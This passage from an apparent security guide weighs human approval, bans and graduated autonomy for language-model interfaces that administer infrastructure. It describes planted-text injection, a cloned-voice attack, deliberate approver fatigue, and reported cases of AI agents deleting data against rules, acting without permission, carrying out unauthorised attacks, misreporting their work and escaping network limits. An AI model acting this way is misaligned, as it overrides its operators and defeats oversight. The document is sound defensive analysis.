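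In the third case, an intruder calls the interface with a copy of the administrator's voice and asks it to open port 8443 to an address he controls. The voice may pass the speaker check. The request is clear and complete, so it needs no clarification from the caller, and it may pass the gate too. But the device in the administrator's pocket shows a request she never made, with an address that isn't in the company's records. She can refuse it and report the attempt, and if she's asleep, the request expires.

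| Step | Ambiguous request | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker check | Correctly passes | May wrongly pass |
| Model | Fills in the missing details wrongly | Drafts what the intruder asked for |
| Policy gate | Rejects the missing end date, then accepts a wrong one | Stops it only if a rule forbids that address |
| Approval device | Shows the wrong server, port and date | Shows a request that the administrator didn't make |
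| Expiry | No help, because she is there and answers | Refuses if she doesn't answer |

To get past the device, the intruder must either have both it and the PIN or persuade the administrator to approve. He might phone her first, claim to be from the security team and tell her to expect a test. The criminals who phoned help desks succeeded with similar stories. The channel can't prevent such a call, but it shows her the true address and server while she decides.

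If a colleague approves instead, the display is less useful against a cloned voice. The colleague sees an accurate description of the rule but can't tell from it who really asked, so he has to call the administrator back on a number he already has.

### How carefully do people approve?

The approval device protects the firewall only if someone reads what it displays. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts; an earlier figure was 93 per cent. Neither figure measures how often people approve a dangerous command.

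Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

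Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests, can explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent, but not why about 83 per cent of testers approved a dangerous command early in a session. Some may not have understood the command. Others may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing they owned was at risk. An administrator responsible for a live firewall has more reason to check a command before approving it.

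The same experiment compared the testers with Anthropic's automatic check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic was promoting the check and chose the commands, so an independent test might show a smaller gap. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding their review after the check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent. An organisation that adds a person to its approval process may get almost no extra protection.

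People did better in Yan's study, published the same month, though the temptations were milder. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions an automatic reviewer forwarded. A third group first set its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

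| Group | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Automatic review first | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Own rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it saw. Yan warns that the two-thirds figure isn't directly comparable, because these participants saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone did. But 12 of the 34 people in the first group also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. In the third group, 17 of the 29 people who saw that request approved it.

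People who use agents at work describe themselves as fairly careful. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, the requests that matter most for infrastructure. These are self-reports from volunteers, and evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests that people may miss more than they think.

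None of this is unique to language models. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them, an effect called habituation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, adds to the problem when the model presents a confident diagnosis next to its proposal, as the agents did in Pasquini and colleagues' telemetry experiments.

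An attacker can also tire the approver deliberately by getting the interface to send dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. The policy gate should cap the number of requests an approver receives in an hour. When requests reach the cap, the gate should stop the interface and raise an alarm.

### Making approval more than a habit

The usual advice is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that sending every risky action to a person can be less safe than sending fewer, because each request makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one carelessly. This is a good reason to let the interface restart a virtual machine within fixed limits without approval, so that reviewers see only the requests that need judgement.

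Reducing the number of requests alone is unlikely to be enough. In Yan's study, automatic review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but participants approved about as many unrequested actions as without it. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session. The content of the request also matters. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that its agent submits for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The 39 per cent suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how much danger they catch, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach.

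For infrastructure, one approval could therefore cover a complete job, such as patching twelve named hosts in a stated order and stopping under specified conditions. The approval has to list the exact operations, because approving a vague plan to "update the cluster" would let the model choose them.

Under two-person approval, an operation runs only if two people independently agree to it. How much this helps depends on how carefully each person checks the operation. If each of two reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would catch about 25 per cent. If each caught 90 per cent, they would catch 99 per cent. Real pairs will do worse because the second reviewer may rely on the first, so the device should hide the first decision until the second reviewer has decided.

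As with several key holders, one malicious administrator or one stolen device is not enough to carry out the operation. But a second qualified person has to be reachable at any hour. A small water company may not have such a person, and may have to reserve this measure for operations that can wait until office hours.

A delay between approval and execution gives people a second chance to notice a mistake. It suits deletions, which are seldom urgent, but not a firewall change during an attack. Railway's 48-hour period for undoing a deletion would have made the PocketOS accident a minor nuisance. A delay helps only if someone looks again, so the system should notify the owner of the affected machine as well as the person who approved the request.

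Read-back asks the approver to state the important details instead of recognising them, as pilots do when they repeat a controller's instruction. In the firewall example, the device could hide the port number and prompt the administrator to enter the port she wants to open. If she entered 8443 and the model's draft contained 22, the request would fail even if she hadn't read the screen. With a cloned voice, she would have no number to enter, which might make her stop and think. Read-back only works if she knows the right answer from somewhere other than the conversation. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested it, so these studies don't show how much it would improve on a simple button.

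An organisation can also use Anthropic's method to measure its own approvers, by occasionally sending them a dangerous request that will never run and recording whether they refuse it. If most of them approve the test requests, the organisation shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

Despite its results, Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Given the 13.6 per cent refusal rate, this advice makes sense only if the review differs from what the testers did. The approver would need to receive fewer requests, see the consequences on the display and know the system.

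### Access when the main system fails

On 4 October 2021, Facebook went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. Someone issued a command that was meant to assess capacity but instead took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, much as a policy gate would, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

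The failure then spread to the systems engineers needed for the repair. Facebook's name servers, which direct other computers to its websites, stop advertising their location when they can't reach the data centres. When the backbone went down, they all did this at the same time. Without them, many of the company's internal tools for investigating outages stopped working too.

Facebook had an out-of-band network for such an emergency, but it was also down, and Facebook didn't explain why in its account of the outage. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even in person. Bruce Schneier, in *Facebook Is Down*, passed on a report that staff keycards had failed because they relied on an unreachable server. He was writing during the outage, and Facebook didn't mention keycards in its own account.

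Facebook considers its security measures worth the delay they caused its engineers, because intruders are a daily threat and such outages are rare. That is a fair defence of the measures, but it doesn't justify a recovery route that fails along with the system it is meant to repair.

The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a similar problem in July 2022, when a configuration error crashed its core routers. The outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. According to BIV, a Canadian business news site reporting on an independent review, the company's operations centre and other critical sites had no connection through another provider. Rogers had to send staff to remote sites.

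Dependencies of this kind can also develop unnoticed. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later incident at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta uses a scheduler to start and stop the software in its data centres. A faulty update made the scheduler stop running programs, including one that held the scheduler's own records, so the scheduler failed too. Engineers couldn't reverse the update in the normal way because that required the scheduler.

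This time the engineers had a separate set of tools that can start essential software without a scheduler. They used them to start a temporary copy with the faulty code turned off, and then reversed the update. Meta had released the update in stages, so only one data centre failed, and most users noticed only a short interruption. Engineers rarely need these recovery tools, so Meta now holds mandatory drills with them.

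An attended channel should run on separate hardware, reach approvers over a separate network connection and check their identities without relying on a server that the interface can change. If the approval service runs as a virtual machine on the hypervisor that the interface manages, mistakenly shutting down that hypervisor also removes the means of approving its restart. A bad firewall rule can also cut off an approval device that connects through the company's wireless network.

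Even a well-built channel will sometimes fail, so administrators need emergency access that bypasses both the interface and the channel. This is usually a powerful account whose password or key stays sealed in a safe. Using the account should alert several people at once, and the organisation should replace the password or key afterwards. The interface must never hold either, because a model that can use the emergency account can avoid every approval. The organisation should test emergency access in drills with the interface, the approval service and the main network all switched off.

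## Should some operations be closed to these interfaces altogether?

The levels suggested for hypervisors, firewalls, keys and logs close ten operations to the interface, including deleting a key, reading a secret's value and turning off logging. An organisation could instead let the model propose all ten and rely on a person with an approval device to refuse the bad requests. The case for closing an operation completely has four premises:

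1. Nobody can rule out a wrong tool call, because the model may misread an honest request or follow planted text.
2. The operation can cause a loss that nobody can undo.
3. People who approve operations miss some of the wrong ones, and their attention fades as requests pile up.
4. Administrators can perform the operation another way at little cost.

The argument needs its fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. Restarting a virtual machine can also do permanent harm if a hospital's records system runs on it, so the first three premises alone would rule out restarts and almost everything else worth delegating.

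A ban also has to remove the route to the operation, since the PocketOS agent had rules against destructive commands and broke them.

### Will better models make a ban unnecessary?

Models are getting better at resisting planted text. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 withstood every attack without outside protection, so a ban based on the failures of older models could remain in place after the reason for it no longer applies.

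Progress may also be slow. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults. He fears language models will repeat this pattern, and unlike databases, they have no complete fix.

A more capable model can be worse at staying within its instructions. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it announced it had shelved the model after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping to the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes failed to disclose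 accurately what it had or hadn't done.

The improvement and the decline may be connected. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. Persistence is useful when a script is broken, but dangerous when the model lacks permission to proceed. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in any safety work.

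These press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives figures for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, from simulated security tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others use, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked even after testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs it wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then took the action anyway.

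The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected the simulation, so the figures don't predict how often an administrative assistant would exceed its instructions. They are still good evidence that written limits can't substitute for withholding credentials.

OpenAI found the problem in testing and held the model back, which suggests that an organisation should test each new version before giving it the old version's permissions.

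### Do human administrators do any better?

People also make mistakes. A Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume by hand, and criminals have reached hypervisors by deceiving help-desk workers over the phone. If people make these mistakes more often than models do, banning models from an operation could make infrastructure less safe.

No published study appears to give administrators and language models the same administrative tasks and compare the harm they cause. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's experiment, in which an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, but the testers were reviewing commands rather than administering systems. The configuration benchmarks compare a model's work with a correct answer, so they don't show how a tired engineer would have scored. In a useful study, researchers would count the harm that nobody caught in time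 and try to deceive both the administrators and the models.

Even without such data, there are two reasons to be more careful with the model than with a help-desk worker. Text that fools one copy of a model may fool every copy, so an attacker can reuse it against many organisations, whereas a caller has to persuade each worker separately. Administrators also need their own route to every operation for emergencies, so opening an operation to the model adds another route. If an operation happens only five times a year, delegating it prevents very few human errors. The objection to closing an operation is much stronger for restarts, because delegating 2,000 of them removes as many chances for a person to pick the wrong machine.

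### Are the losses really permanent?

Whether a loss is permanent often depends on the platform. At the time of the PocketOS accident, a ban on deleting Railway volumes would have been sensible for requests sent by software but probably excessive for the control panel, where users had 48 hours to undo a deletion.

An organisation should record the reason for each ban, so that someone can lift the ban when the reason no longer applies. A waiting period isn't possible for disclosing a secret, and for deleting a key it doesn't always remove the reason for a ban, because someone may need the key to open a rarely used archive long after the wait ends.

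### Scripts already have these powers

Organisations have for years let simple scripts delete old logs, cancel expired passwords and shut down idle machines, so denying a language model the same powers may seem inconsistent.

An administrator can read and test a script before it runs, and the script follows the same steps each time. A language model instead chooses the operation and the target each time, based on text that strangers may have written.

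The comparison suggests a compromise in which the model can start a tested job but can't choose what the job does. The secret-rotation job already works this way. Sometimes the script is enough without a model. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these alternatives may carry less risk than an agent.

### When an attack moves faster than an approval

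The case for letting an interface act without approval is strongest during an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) explains that attackers use AI to shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which leaves defenders less time to respond. It suggests using AI to run several playbooks (prepared response steps) in parallel "at machine speed", while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

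Suppose an intruder starts encrypting a company's machines at three in the morning, one a minute. The on-call administrator needs 15 minutes to wake up, read the request and approve it, and by then the company has lost 15 machines. If the interface can disconnect machines from the network without approval as soon as monitoring software detects the encryption, the company might lose only two. At an invented cost of $5,000 a machine, the 13 additional machines lost while waiting for approval cost $65,000. If wrongly disconnecting one workstation for an hour costs $100, the company could accept up to 650 false alarms for each real attack.

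Letting the interface disconnect machines is riskier if an intruder can plant false signs of encryption and so choose which machine it disconnects. As with blocking addresses, the interface needs a list of machines it cannot disconnect and an hourly cap on disconnections.

People can also be too slow to stop a misbehaving AI system. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 involving a different OpenAI model. During training, an agent that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an organisation can't rely on people watching the interface to stop it in time.

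The need for speed justifies letting the interface carry out some containment measures, but it is little reason to open most of the ten closed operations, since deleting a key or disabling a log doesn't stop an intruder. There are two plausible exceptions. One is changing management access to shut out an intruder who has logged in to the firewall. For this, the organisation can prepare a job that ends every management session except the emergency account's, and let an administrator start it with a single command. The other is reading raw logs during an investigation. Fixed queries and redacted lines will answer many questions, but an investigator may lose time reading the rest of the logs without the interface.

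### Would staff work around a ban?

A ban may lead staff to use unapproved tools. An administrator who can't ask the official assistant about a raw log might paste it into a personal chatbot account, where the organisation can neither redact the log nor record what she shared. It's unclear how often infrastructure administrators do this.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to keep sensitive information out of unapproved AI tools, including consumer services. Removing an operation from the official interface doesn't prevent such leaks, because an administrator can still use her own access to copy information into an unapproved tool. Limits on the underlying systems are more reliable. For example, if the key store sends a password only to the program that needs it, the administrator has no password to paste. She is also less likely to use an unapproved tool if the approved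 route is nearly as quick, such as a link that opens the relevant log lines in an ordinary viewer.

### What security agencies advise

Guidance from six agencies, which ASD's ACSC published in May 2026, tells organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends human review or approval wherever "the cost of error is high", such as for system resets, network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) and deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

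These recommendations are somewhat inconsistent, because an organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have no deletions of critical records to approve. The approvals may be meant as an extra safeguard, since ASD's ACSC also wants controls that stop an agent from moving on to riskier work by itself. On a strict reading, an interface should not even propose deleting a virtual machine. A looser reading would allow the proposal, but restarting machines without asking would still go beyond the advice if "system resets" includes restarts.

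The agencies are stricter about operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes such as pumps and generators. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. By "safety" they mean physical safety. They advise against this use because the models can invent plausible but false information, which could lead operators to run equipment in unsafe conditions.

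Closing some operations to language models would not ban all AI from the control room. CISA describes small predictive models that run close to the machinery and detect faults, and places language models mainly in the business network, where they might work on exported data. It advises organisations to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Staff should also have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and keep the skills to use it.

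CISA also recommends an arrangement close to the closed level. The control network sends the AI system the data it needs, preferably over a one-way connection, and the AI system has no lasting access to that network. A model could then warn the water company that a pump is wearing out, but planted text could not make the model stop the pump.

That protection fails if the pumps' control software shares a hypervisor with payroll and the interface can manage the hypervisor. The interface could then interrupt the pumps by restarting the wrong virtual machine, even with no connection to the control network. Any machine the pumps depend on should therefore fall under the stricter advice, even if it sits in an office server room.

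The Australian Signals Directorate, the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, allows more autonomous action in cyber defence. It recommends limiting such actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". A one-hour block on an outside address fits that description. But in the same list it also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and every block changes the state of a firewall. The two recommendations are consistent only if a person can approve a type of action in advance.

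The agency kept to this position after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded that agentic AI could still be a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and that organisations should begin with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. It also noted that OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the usual safeguards.

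Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what it can do. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an interface that had just read a stranger's support ticket would temporarily lose all its privileged operations. The rule is safer than a fixed list of bans, but it would leave the interface unable to repair most faults, because finding a fault usually means reading logs that outsiders can write to.

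### What the law requires

All of these documents are advice, and CISA states that following its guidance is voluntary. None of the documents lists administrative operations that a language model must never perform.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, regulates this use of AI but doesn't prohibit it. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, ensure it keeps records, and design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

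At a water company, an assistant that decides when to shut a valve to prevent dangerous pressure is probably a safety component, but one that restarts office servers probably is not. The Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity, and this exclusion may cover much firewall work.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed their start for systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new timetable.

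### Comparing three policies

An organisation can ban an operation, require approval each time, or widen the interface's autonomy as it builds up a good record.

| Policy | Main strength | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban | Holds even if the model follows every planted instruction | Costs time, and may outlast its reason | Rare operations with permanent or hidden harm |
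| Approval each time | A person may catch what the rules miss | Depends on attention and adds delay | Occasional operations whose effects a screen can show |
| Autonomy by track record | Saves the most time | Reveals little about rare disasters or attackers | Frequent, reversible operations with small losses |

ASD's ACSC recommends the third policy, which it calls "graduated autonomy", and advises reducing an agent's access after failures. This works well for frequent operations but, for simple statistical reasons, not for rare ones.

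If an operation has a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of *n* attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* attempts without a failure, an organisation can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

For operations that are rarely performed, a good record can't justify more autonomy within any useful period. After 2,000 restarts without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.15 per cent, which may be good enough for a restart. After 50 deletions of virtual machines without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 deletions, which is 60 years at 50 a year, or 600 years for a company that deletes five keys a year.

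The calculation also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones. A record from a year without attacks doesn't show what happens when someone attacks the interface, and a new model version starts with no record. The record must come from the policy gate and the tools, as the audit logs do.

### What evidence should change an operation's level?

A higher score on a general benchmark isn't enough to raise an operation's level, because the benchmark doesn't test what the interface can do with a particular organisation's credentials.

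| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From closed to propose | The loss has become recoverable and a drill has confirmed it, and approvers refuse nearly all dangerous test requests |
| From propose to execute | The record is long enough to show a low failure rate, outside testers who adapt their attacks can't exceed the limits, and waiting for approval causes real losses |
| Down a level | The interface exceeds its limits, a recovery drill fails, or the organisation changes the model, its tools or the text it reads |

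Each step up requires all the evidence in its row, but any one item is enough for a step down. For example, an organisation that gives the interface access to a new log source should require approvals again until it has tested what a stranger could achieve by writing to that source.

David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one before it does any harm. If the interface suddenly starts requesting operations that the gate refuses, the organisation should reduce the interface's permissions while someone investigates.

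Reading a secret's value could move up from the closed level if the key store replaced its permanent passwords with tokens that expire within minutes and work from only one machine. A leaked token would be nearly useless, although using a broker would still be safer. Deleting logs should stay closed even if models become much more accurate, because an attacker could still use the interface to destroy evidence.

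The owner of the affected system should decide on each change, since the team that runs the interface benefits from having fewer approvals. Permission to execute should also have an end date. If nobody reviews the evidence by then, the operation should return to the propose level.
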